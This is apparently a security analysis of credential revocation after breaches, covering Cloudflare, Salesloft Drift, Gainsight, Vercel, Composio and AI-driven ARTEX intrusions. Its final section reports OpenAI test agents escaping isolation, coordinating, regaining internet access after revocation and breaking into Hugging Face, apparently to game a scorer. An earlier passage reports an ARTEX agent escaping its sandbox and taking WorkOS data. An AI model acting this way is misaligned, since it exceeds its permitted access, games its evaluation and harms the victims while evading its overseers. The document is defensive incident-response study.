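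Replacing a credential can also break the service that depends on it. In *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, Jones describes how engineers mistakenly gave a new credential to the development copy of a storage service, then deleted the old one that the live service was still using. For 67 minutes, every attempt to write data failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read it. Cloudflare now requires staff to confirm from the logs that the service is using the new credential before they delete the old one. The Stack reported a similar failure at Microsoft, where an automated system deleted a signing key that staff had marked to be kept.

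Records of use therefore help most in deciding when an operator can delete an old credential without causing an outage. To prevent such outages, AWS lets customers block the deletion of recently used encryption keys. In an emergency this safeguard can hinder containment, because a thief's use of a key also counts as recent use. An operator who knows that someone has stolen a credential may have to delete it and accept the outage.

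A large part of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on Code Red from 27 November until 5 January. They replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and rebuilt and restarted every machine in the company's global network. They also searched tickets and source code for forgotten secrets, and looked for accounts that the intruder might have created, because rotating credentials would not have found either. Even so, Cloudflare lost data in 2025 through tokens held by another supplier.

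## How the Salesloft Drift tokens were revoked after the data had been copied

That supplier was Salesloft, which makes Drift, a chatbot that visitors to Cloudflare's website could use to contact the company. Drift had access to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, where Cloudflare kept its support tickets. In August 2025 an intruder used that access to copy their text. Salesloft and Salesforce then cut Drift off from every customer's Salesforce account at once, but the intruder had already finished copying Cloudflare's tickets.

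Drift connected to Salesforce through OAuth and stored the tokens for all its customers. Anyone who stole those tokens could enter many companies' Salesforce accounts without attacking the companies directly.

The intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to the company's *Trust Center*, and used it to download code from several repositories and add a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens. According to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the thefts from Salesforce accounts lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August. The campaign affected hundreds of organisations.

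### From the first login to the bulk copy

Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually exact timeline of what happened in its own account:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The intruder logs in with Drift's credential and lists the kinds of record in the account |
| 13 August, 19:33 | The intruder examines how support tickets are structured and reads some ticket data |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | The intruder counts accounts, contacts and users, looks at how staff handle tickets, and checks how much data the system lets a program request |
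| 16 August, 19:28 | The intruder counts the tickets |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | The intruder copies the text of the tickets |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | The intruder deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The intruder prepared for four and a half days, then copied the data in 202 seconds. Cloudflare saw no activity from the intruder after 17 August, so the intruder may no longer have needed the connection by the time it was revoked on 20 August.

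Reviewing who had access to the tickets would not have exposed the theft while it was happening. Drift was supposed to have access, and the intruder was using Drift's tokens, so only an activity log could have shown a difference between the two.

### One revocation for every customer

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. They could do this without knowing where the intruder kept the stolen copies of the tokens.

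Salesforce and Salesloft didn't have to work out which customers the intruder had stolen from before revoking the tokens. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), they invalidated the tokens and then notified the affected customers. Cloudflare and Workday, both Drift customers, learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after the intruder had lost access. If each customer had been responsible for cutting Drift off, the intruder would have kept access to both companies for those three days.

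This is the best case for revocation in the episode, but the companies had to decide which tokens "all" covered. They revoked the Salesforce tokens because they had seen the problem there. Salesloft said at the time that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to Google Workspace, and had used them on 9 August to read email from a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, eight days after the first revocation. The companies might have revoked them sooner if they had reviewed everything in Drift's token store rather than activity at Salesforce.

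Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Salesloft could not revoke these keys itself, so it had to ask customers to revoke the old key and create a new one at each outside service.

Revoking the tokens also did not end the break-in that had exposed them. On the day of the revocation, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would put new tokens into Drift. Salesforce disabled Drift's connection on 28 August, so customers could no longer reconnect. Salesloft saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity, but Mandiant, the security firm it hired, dated the intrusion in its final summary from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline.

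Later that day Salesforce also disabled its connections to all other Salesloft products. There was no sign that the intruder had misused them, and Salesforce restored them on 7 September. For those ten days, Salesloft's customers could not import records from Salesforce or send updates back to it. Cutting off too much can disrupt customers' work, but they could recover from this interruption, whereas they could not undo the copying of their tickets.

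### The secrets in the copied text

Customers sometimes paste a password or token into a support request to help staff fix a problem, and the intruder was counting on this. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the campaign's main aim was to collect credentials. After copying the data, the intruder searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

Revoking Drift's token could not disable a token that the intruder had found in a ticket. The two had reached the intruder by separate routes:

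- Cloudflare's administrator → Drift → intruder's copy of Drift's token
- Cloudflare's customer → support ticket → intruder's copy of the customer's token

Cascading revocation from Drift's token ends all access delegated from it, but it doesn't affect the customer's token, which a different party had issued for a different system, perhaps years earlier. The intruder found the customer's token by reading a ticket, a step that no delegation graph records. The helper agent got the reporting account's password in the same way.

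To cut off this second kind of access, Cloudflare had to find out what the intruder had read. The intruder had tried to prevent that by deleting the export job 24 seconds after it finished, which removed the main evidence. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs and found that the intruder had taken the text of tickets but no attachments, so staff knew to search the ticket text.

Cloudflare staff could then search the text the intruder had copied, because the originals were still in place. They wrote tools to find strings that matched the format of a Cloudflare credential or were random enough to be a secret. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and rotated each one immediately. Cloudflare has seen no suspicious activity involving any of them.

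This was a good result, but the 104 tokens were only the Cloudflare tokens that the search found. The tickets may have contained other secrets, since a password in the middle of a sentence may look like any other word. Cloudflare could rotate only the tokens it had issued, so customers who had pasted in keys for other services had to replace those themselves. Cloudflare formally notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the copying, and told them to treat anything they had shared in a ticket as compromised. Brightcove, another victim, gave its customers similar advice about client secrets, API tokens and passwords.

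The intruder and the defenders were therefore searching the same text for the same strings, but the intruder had started at least six days earlier. Larsen and colleagues advise victims to run TruffleHog, a free program that scans text for secrets. The intruder had used the same program on 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, to test a Cloudflare API token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers. The test failed because the token was no longer valid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests the intruder may have found it in another Drift customer's data.

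Rotation could not protect the rest of the copied data, which included the names, email addresses, phone numbers and descriptions of customers' problems in the tickets. Cloudflare could tell customers that a stranger had this information, but could not take it back.

### How early revocation would have had to come

Cloudflare's timeline makes it possible to estimate what an earlier revocation would have saved:

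| If revocation had come on | The intruder would already have had | Cloudflare would have saved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August, before 19:33 | A list of the kinds of record in the account | All the ticket text |
| 16 August | Some ticket data, and details of how the support desk worked | Everything that only the bulk copy took |
| 18 August | The full copy | Only tickets written after the copying |

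Revoking access within about 21 hours of the login on 12 August would have made the later search for secrets unnecessary, but someone would have had to notice the login in that time. Revocation on 16 August would have left Cloudflare with less data to search, although the company doesn't disclose how much ticket data the intruder had read by then, or whether it included any of the 104 tokens. By 18 August, revocation would have made almost no difference to Cloudflare, except perhaps to bring the warning forward. It could still have helped other companies whose data the intruder had not yet copied.

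Salesloft says all genuine traffic from Drift's integrations comes from a known set of internet addresses, and that customers should treat any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere as suspect. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's account on 12 August, from an address that Salesloft later listed as malicious. An automatic check against Drift's own addresses would have raised an alarm at that login. If Salesforce had accepted Drift tokens only from those addresses, it would have refused the login, and nobody would have needed to revoke access.

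An analyst who checked only the name of the hosting company could have thought the login was normal, because Drift ran on AWS and the intruder's first address also belonged to AWS. Telling them apart required the exact list of Drift's IP addresses. Salesloft pointed customers to that list after the breach, and it is unclear how many had it beforehand.

The later signals were weaker, because a program that connects a chatbot to customer records might have reasons to count tickets or check its request limits. But together, the queries on 14 August looked like someone exploring an unfamiliar system, which Drift had no need to do. Someone watching for that pattern would have had three days to act before the bulk copy.

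On 17 August the intruder logged in from a new address, started the export 33 seconds later, and finished it 202 seconds after that. In 2023 Cloudflare's staff took 35 minutes to disable an account after an alert. At that speed they would have revoked the token about half an hour after the export finished. Only an automatic limit on large exports, or automatic revocation, could have stopped the copying once it started.

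Nobody has disclosed what led to the revocation on 20 August. Salesforce says its security teams detected unusual activity, while Salesloft says it detected a security issue in Drift. The thefts had begun on 8 August, so even a revocation on 13 August would have come too late for some customers.

A more recent case suggests that even a fast response may not prevent all loss. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how an intruder planted code in the part of Klue's sales software that connects to Salesforce and collected customers' tokens on 11 June 2026. Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, and Klue rotated the credentials the same morning. This was far quicker than the response to the Drift thefts, but Salesforce still warned in its *Security Advisory* on Klue that the intruder might have reached some customers' data.

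### Whether the same order held at Gainsight, Vercel and Composio

The Gainsight breach of November 2025 followed much the same order. Gainsight makes software for managing customer relationships, and it too held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. Its chief technology officer, Parameswaran, writes that someone tested about 250 old tokens on 22 October and, between 16 and 19 November, used those that still worked. On 19 November Salesforce noticed requests that did not come from Gainsight's addresses and revoked every active token for the connection. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, reports a longer exposure in its *Cybersecurity Alert*, stating that Salesforce confirmed unauthorised access to customer data between 23 October and 19 November.

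The bulk test gave 25 days' warning by Gainsight's dates, or one day's by the dates in FINRA's alert. The tokens had been open to misuse for far longer than that, because they dated from between October 2017 and August 2023 and had no fixed expiry date. Gainsight could not find out how the thief got them because its logs went back only one year, but Salesforce could still revoke them.

By late November, only about 23% of the stolen tokens were still in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the rest over the years. A company can delete a token from its own records without the issuer cancelling it, so Salesforce might still have accepted some of the replaced tokens, though Parameswaran doesn't say how many.

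The central revocation also did not cover many Gainsight credentials. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025) lists more than a dozen other services for which some customers had to rotate keys. Gainsight first set a deadline of 19 January 2026, then extended it to 13 February, almost three months after Salesforce had revoked Gainsight's tokens.

The order of events was worse at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, because Context.ai, the company where the theft began, had shut down its own systems without revoking the stolen tokens. Context.ai's AI office software let agents act in users' other accounts, and a Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the software every permission it requested. In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment, called in investigators and closed the environment, but this did not disable the OAuth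 tokens that the intruder had probably already taken from some users. Its *Security Update* (2026) says the company learned of the probable theft only in April, partly from Vercel.

The intruder used one such token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) explains that the intruder then took over the employee's account and worked through internal systems to customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, often including keys and passwords. Neither company says when the intruder first used the token, so we cannot tell whether revoking it in March would have prevented the breach. Revoking it would at least have stopped the intruder from using it to get in after that.

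Vercel's response resembled Cloudflare's work on the tickets. Staff searched logs of who had read environment variables, and a wider search found a small number of compromised accounts that the first had missed. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project or even a whole account was not enough, and that they had to rotate their secrets first, because the stolen ones might still give access to their production systems. Meanwhile, The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters was offering the stolen data for $2 million, and a buyer would not need any access to Vercel to use it.

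Composio's breach in May 2026 was the hardest to clean up by revocation alone. Composio connects AI agents to other companies' services, so it holds credentials for many of those services. Composio (2026) says an intruder got in through an internal AI tool that monitored its systems, and eventually ran code in the environment where Composio carries out agents' actions. The intruder took the tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections and a few dozen other connections. Composio revoked those tokens and every other user's GitHub token. It also revoked 5,241 of its own API keys from a cache the intruder had probably reached, then deleted every key created before the night of 22 May. It acted within days, and some customers' products stopped working as a result.

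Even so, Composio could not revoke the credentials for under 5% of connections, because the outside service gave it no way to do so. Google, for example, refuses ordinary requests to revoke some tokens that still work, such as those for an application that a company's administrator has approved. The administrator has to remove the application instead. Composio also asked more than 50 outside services to look for exposed credentials themselves.

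The intruder also used stolen tokens for Composio employees' Gmail accounts to read emailed login links and get into the internal systems that accepted them. Revoking the Gmail tokens stopped the intruder from reading any more links, but Composio still had to check the systems the intruder had already entered.

One of the stolen GitHub tokens gave access to Composio's own source code. Composio could not undo whatever the intruder had read, so it disguised parts of the running code to make knowledge of the original less useful for finding weaknesses. It took its customer dashboard offline while it did this. Composio has not said whether the intruder read customers' emails or files, so it is unclear how much of the harm there came before revocation.

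These cases can't show how often revocation comes too late, because a company that cancels a stolen token before anyone uses it has little to announce. Public accounts come mostly from companies that were slower or less lucky. The cases do show that operators shouldn't assume a revocation has worked. Composio warns customers that deleting a connection on its site does not guarantee that the outside service will reject the token. Hyperagent, a Composio customer, reports in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that it switched off its Composio connections and then checked for itself that the tokens Composio said it had revoked no longer worked.

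## The ARTEX intrusions and how fast access must be cut off

The intruder in Cloudflare's Salesforce account spent days preparing before copying data in 202 seconds. In a case Microsoft disclosed on 5 November 2026, an AI agent went from its first search to taking data in five minutes. It searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked secret that an application used to log in, and signed in to the victim's Microsoft cloud as that application. It then began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys.

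Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing program, to search for exposed secrets. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator gives ARTEX a goal, and agents built on language models plan and carry out the steps. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it on 26 July, and attackers were using it within weeks. Autumn-27 closed the source code in October, but by then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it.

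In the five-minute case, the agent's first batch of requests to the key store failed, but it succeeded with corrected requests about 28 seconds later. These details come from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. The article places the case in the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* points out that Microsoft attributes it to agentic software in general, without naming ARTEX. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this is a single case, which does not establish an average.

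Other intrusions took longer. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. It found that some attackers went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports that these were the fastest cases the FBI had seen. Google reported attackers who went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an intrusion at the security company Barracuda that began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in the 44 hours before anyone detected it.

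In the five-minute case the agent did what its operator, an attacker, wanted, so this isn't an example of a company losing control of its own agent. But it shows how quickly such an agent can use a credential, whoever is running it. ARTEX has also caused an accidental intrusion. In November the developer platform WorkOS confirmed that a security researcher had been running benchmark tests with ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated environment and took customer data from an internal WorkOS sales application. The researcher deleted the data. WorkOS had been slow to notice the agent's requests, and it had to rotate credentials as it would have after a deliberate attack.

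### Detection and decision

Containment time has three parts. Detection lasts from the intruder's first use of the access until a person or program raises an alarm. Decision lasts from the alarm until a person or an automated rule triggers the cutoff. Enforcement lasts from then until the last service stops allowing the access.

Microsoft's five minutes include the agent's initial search of public code, which the victim could not see in its own logs. The victim's first chance to detect anything was the sign-in, so it had less than five minutes, though the published accounts don't say how much less.

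That sign-in was also hard to recognise. The agent used a valid credential, so the log recorded a routine, successful application login. Attacks with ARTEX can be much easier to notice. In October a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used it to attack customers of ConnectWise, a company that supplies software to IT managers. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the agents made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords, all of which failed. The group had also stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's applications, and it used four of them to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. An alarm that counts failed logins would have detected the harmless password guessing but missed these sign-ins, which were the dangerous part of the attack.

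The attackers' speed does give defenders something to look for. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Google's analysts as saying that frameworks like ARTEX "trade stealth for velocity". Microsoft considers bursts of varied, abnormal requests from one source the most reliable sign of ARTEX. An alarm for 200 sign-ins in four minutes could go off within seconds, but one application reading one key store may produce no burst until the reading has started.

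Security teams usually measure the time taken to decide. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical team that meets its target of acknowledging every alert within five minutes, but only after the data has gone. At that point the analyst has only begun to investigate. In 2023, Cloudflare took 35 minutes to disable an account after an alert, which is a more realistic figure for people who have to work out what they are seeing.

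### Why a revoked token can keep working

Enforcement can take longer than the other two parts together, because many access tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes into the token what its holder may do and when it expires, then signs it. A service that receives the token checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This saves a network request at every use, but it also means the service can't tell whether the issuer has since revoked the token.

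RFC 7009, the 2013 OAuth revocation standard, leaves this gap open. It requires issuers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. RFC 7009 acknowledges that stopping a self-contained token at once needs some exchange between the issuer and the service, which it doesn't define. As an alternative, it suggests short-lived tokens, which limit the delay to the longest time a token can last.

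In Microsoft's cloud, an access token usually lasts between 60 and 90 minutes. If an administrator deletes the leaked secret, nobody can use it to get a new token, but a token issued a minute earlier works until it expires. Microsoft built continuous access evaluation to shorten the wait. The issuer notifies participating services of certain events, such as an administrator disabling an account, and those services reject the account's tokens. The notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Tokens under this system can last up to 28 hours, so a service that misses the notice could accept one for longer than before.

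Which services a cutoff covers matters as much as how fast it works. The agent used its stolen secret to sign in as the application itself, rather than as a user. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, continuous evaluation of such sign-ins covered only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to users, mail and files, and not requests to Key Vault. An administrator can instead remove the application's permission on Key Vault, in effect editing an access list, but Microsoft warns that such changes can take up to ten minutes to take effect.

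AWS handles the problem differently. A program that takes on a role (a set of permissions) receives temporary credentials, which last between 15 minutes and 12 hours and can't be recalled. But AWS checks the role's permissions at every request, so an administrator can attach a rule that refuses any session issued before a given moment. The AWS console sets that moment about 30 seconds in the future, to cover sessions that start while the rule is still spreading through its systems. After that moment, anyone who can still take on the role can start a new session, so the administrator also has to find out how the intruder got the first one.

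Plain keys can be faster to disable than any of these. Bertram (2026), in *Rotate Azure AI Service Keys with Zero Downtime*, explains that when a customer regenerates a key for Microsoft's AI services, the old key stops working immediately. But each resource has two keys, and either one gives access, so an intruder who has copied both keeps access until the customer has regenerated both.

### Two minutes against an hour

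Suppose the agent signs in three minutes after starting its search. It begins taking data two minutes later, so the company has two minutes to contain it. Suppose also that access tokens last 60 minutes. The detection and decision times below are invented and favor the company.

| Response | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst deletes the leaked secret | 2 min | 5 min | up to 60 min | up to 67 min |
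| A rule deletes the leaked secret | 20 s | none | up to 60 min | just over 60 min |
| A rule disables the application, and the key store receives notices from the issuer | 20 s | none | up to 15 min | just over 15 min |
| A rule adds the application to a block list that the key store checks at every request | 20 s | none | 20 s | 40 s |

The first two totals are upper limits, which apply if the agent gets a fresh token just before the company deletes the secret. With only its first token, the agent would lose access an hour after signing in, however the company deleted the secret.

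Replacing the analyst with a rule saves less than seven of the 67 minutes. A company that buys faster alarms and automatic decisions will still lose the data if it waits for tokens to expire. Only the last response is faster than the agent, and it depends on how the key store was built long before the attack.

Revoking access late can still limit some kinds of harm, because they grow steadily with time. Google's security firm Mandiant investigated intruders who broke into cloud accounts to run language models at the owners' expense. In one case, a botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the leaked credentials. Charges in some of these incidents passed $100,000 in a day, or about $4,200 an hour. Revoking access an hour sooner in these cases saves an hour's charges, but it doesn't help if an intruder has already finished copying data in bulk.

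Losing the contents of a key store is worse than losing support tickets, because each stolen key may give access to something else. As with the password copied from the repository, revoking the application's access doesn't disable these keys, so the agent can keep using them until the company rotates each one.

The company could also have acted before the search began. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian has an interest in making this sound alarming, but if the figure is even roughly right, many owners had years to revoke a secret that an agent can exploit in minutes. Some may have thought that deleting the secret from their code was enough. In a test by GitGuardian's researchers, an ARTEX agent recovered an AWS key that a developer had added and then removed in the next change, because the repository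 kept its old versions. In every run in which it investigated, the agent found eight of the nine planted secrets. The model declined to use them, so the test measured only discovery.

### Cutting off at once or finding the extent first

Responders disagree about whether to revoke a stolen credential as soon as they find it. Some argue for revoking it at once because more data may be lost with every minute of access. Others want to know first how far the intruder has got, so that they can remove everything in one operation.

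The second view has official support. In September 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published an advisory, AA20-245A, which lists resetting credentials too early as a common mistake in handling an incident. The agencies reason that an intruder probably has several credentials, so if the victim resets one, the intruder learns of the investigation and switches to another or creates new ones. Hasty action can also destroy evidence in a computer's memory, and may provoke the intruder into something worse, such as setting off ransomware.

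The US standards agency NIST used to advise more directly against delaying containment. The 2012 edition of its incident guide, SP 800-61, warned that delay is dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems, and told organisations to consult their lawyers before trying it. Revision 3, from April 2025, replaced that guide with a set of outcomes to achieve. These include containing incidents and estimating and validating their magnitude, but NIST sets no general order between the two. It explains that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed publication to cover.

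According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese news report, the FBI's alert on ARTEX tells organisations to save their logs and other evidence before revoking credentials, but not to let this delay urgent containment. These instructions conflict less than they seem to for cloud credentials, because revoking a token leaves the issuer's logs intact, whereas switching off a computer erases its memory. Responders who revoke a token do lose the chance to watch what the intruder does next, but that is a smaller loss than the contents of a computer's memory.

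The agencies' advice assumes that responders can work out how far an intrusion has spread faster than the intruder can spread it. That was reasonable for the intruder who waited almost four weeks to use Cloudflare's credentials, but it is much less reasonable for agents that sign in to another company's systems roughly every second. After the ConnectWise attack, the security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers by 16 October. A day later it had found attempts from the same address at almost 1,000, more than 300 of them successful. Waiting for a final count would have given the agents at least another day.

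Secrecy also matters less when the credential came from a public repository. Others may have found it too, and they can use it for as long as it is left active to study one intruder. GitHub tells users to rotate an exposed credential immediately.

But the advisory's other argument, that cutting off only some access leaves the intruder other ways in, is stronger when the intruder is a fast agent. The agent at the key store needed 28 seconds to get past a failed request. An agent that already held a second credential could presumably switch to it about as quickly, without needing to know it had been detected. In one customer's systems, Huntress saw an application give itself the highest administrator role and add new secrets valid until 2028. Rotating the credential stolen from ConnectWise would not have disabled those secrets.

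Not knowing the extent of an intrusion is therefore a reason to cut off more access at the start, rather than to wait. If a responder disables the whole application, none of its secrets can be used to get new tokens, including any that the intruder added, so nobody has to find those first. ConnectWise went further and suspended its cloud backup service and two other products. Responders still have to look afterwards for accounts, keys and role assignments that the intruder created elsewhere, as Cloudflare did after disabling its Smartsheet account. An organisation that already has an inventory of what each application can reach will do this faster, though inventories have gaps, as Cloudflare found.

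Waiting to cut off access may still make sense when people direct the intrusion at a slower pace. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group aimed ARTEX at more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person guiding the agents' important decisions. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got past the initial break-in at nine of them. Such a person could notice a clumsy reset and stop all activity for a month. Before choosing to wait, responders would have to be fairly sure that they were facing someone like this and that nothing valuable was leaving while they watched.

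### What a false alarm costs

If people are too slow, a program has to revoke access. It will sometimes cut off a legitimate application and cause an outage, as Cloudflare's engineers did in March 2025. Checking the logs first, as Bertram recommends for routine rotation, takes too long when an agent needs five minutes.

Whether automatic revocation is worth this depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that an immediate cut prevents, and *C* the cost of cutting off a legitimate program. Acting on the alarm pays when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

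*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

If a theft would cost $1 million and a needless outage $20,000, the company should act on any alarm with more than about a 2% chance of being real. Suppose the company's applications sign in 100,000 times a day and the alarm is wrong once in every 10,000 sign-ins. Acting on every alarm would then cause ten needless outages a day, or 3,650 a year. If there is one real theft a year, a given alarm has about a 0.03% chance of being real, well below the 2% threshold, and the company would spend $73 million on outages to prevent a loss of $1 million.

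*L* also shrinks as enforcement slows. If tokens keep working for an hour after the company revokes access and copying the data takes minutes, ordering the revocation immediately prevents very little, and the company would suffer the outages and still lose the data.

Intruders could exploit a careless rule, such as one that disables every account that comes under attack. In the October attack, agents tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts in eight organisations and got into none of them. Under such a rule, they could have locked out hundreds of employees without guessing any password correctly.

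Making alarms more accurate helps more than making them faster. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」* reports that Microsoft's recommended defences against ARTEX include honeytokens, which are fake credentials planted where an intruder will look. No legitimate program has a reason to use one, so an alarm from a honeytoken is very likely to be real. The alarm also identifies the intruder's address or session, which a program can block at once. A honeytoken does nothing if the agent finds a genuine secret first and doesn't need another.

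A company can also make the automatic action milder. AWS's rule against older sessions does little harm after a false alarm, because a legitimate program can take on the role again and carry on. An intruder who is able to take on the role can do the same, so the rule has limited effect by itself. A company can also set limits that apply before any alarm. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that Cloudflare investigated a stolen token used to request about 400 database dumps in an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm that any succeeded. The token had no rate limit and worked from any internet address. A limit of one dump an hour would have blocked almost all of those requests, even if the security team didn't know about them.

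Eurasia Review goes further, arguing that the service holding the data should refuse requests outside an account's assigned work. In its example, a software vendor organises one customer's engineering drawings and then requests another customer's drawing. The file service can refuse that request and let the rest of the job continue, without working out whether the vendor made a mistake or lost its credentials. A false alarm then blocks only one request. The method works only if someone has written down the job's limits correctly, and it would not have stopped the agent at the key store if the application whose secret the agent stole was allowed to read everything there.

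## How OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare were traced

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, shut out an intruder without knowing who was behind the attack. The intruder was a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but it didn't know they had broken into Hugging Face. The two companies took a week after the attack ended to discover they were investigating the same event.

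The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but the isolation failed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material. Hugging Face believed they were looking for the solutions.

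METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate. METR had too much material to read by hand and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

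### A revocation that lasted two days

OpenAI had already revoked some of its agents' access in early July, before the attack. The agents installed software from a package store inside OpenAI's network, and many used the same credential. In late June, some used that credential to gain administrator rights. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store to pass messages, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

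A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store. On 5 July responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early the next morning they brought up a rebuilt store, having removed the shared credential and blocked the agents' old route. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came up, agents reached the internet by a different route. By that evening they had a new message board, which needed only the minimal permissions for installing software.

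The old credential stopped working, but OpenAI had withdrawn only one way of reaching the internet before it started new agents on the same unsolved tasks. The leaders of the response didn't yet realise that the agents were coordinating. OpenAI had also trained one of the models while the first message board was in use. It thinks that habits from this training, which revoking a credential doesn't remove, probably made a new board a more obvious idea.

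Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started in July. OpenAI would also have had to keep the test off until it understood what the agents were doing.

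### How Hugging Face worked out what to revoke

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next day agents began extracting credentials from Hugging Face's production machines. Once they could run their own code on one machine, they got administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but nobody connected them during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze. Most of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The last action investigators recovered took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after staff had cut network access and more than 57 hours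 after the first production secrets leaked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The company also advised all users to replace their tokens. The disclosure doesn't list the affected credentials, but OpenAI's report names many that the agents obtained. These gave access to databases, cloud accounts, source code, the staff messaging system and Hugging Face's private network. The agents also obtained dozens of keys for other companies' services.

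Staff had to decode what the agents had sent out to find out which credentials were affected. A search made after they worked out the encoding found four times as many stolen secrets as a plain search of the logs. If Hugging Face had revoked only the secrets found by the plain search, most of the known stolen secrets would have kept working. Its wider precautionary replacement also protected it against anything both searches missed.

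The agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it recovered some of the agents' logs from this base while fighting off the intrusion. Staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, which refused because the material looked like an attack. They then used an open model on their own machines and finished in hours a job that they estimate would usually take days.

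Hugging Face couldn't tell from this who was running the agents, because their requests came through a stranger's computer and carried Hugging Face's own credentials. The 16 July disclosure states that the company didn't know which model had powered the attack and had reported the incident to law enforcement. It had revoked access without knowing this.

### How the two investigations met

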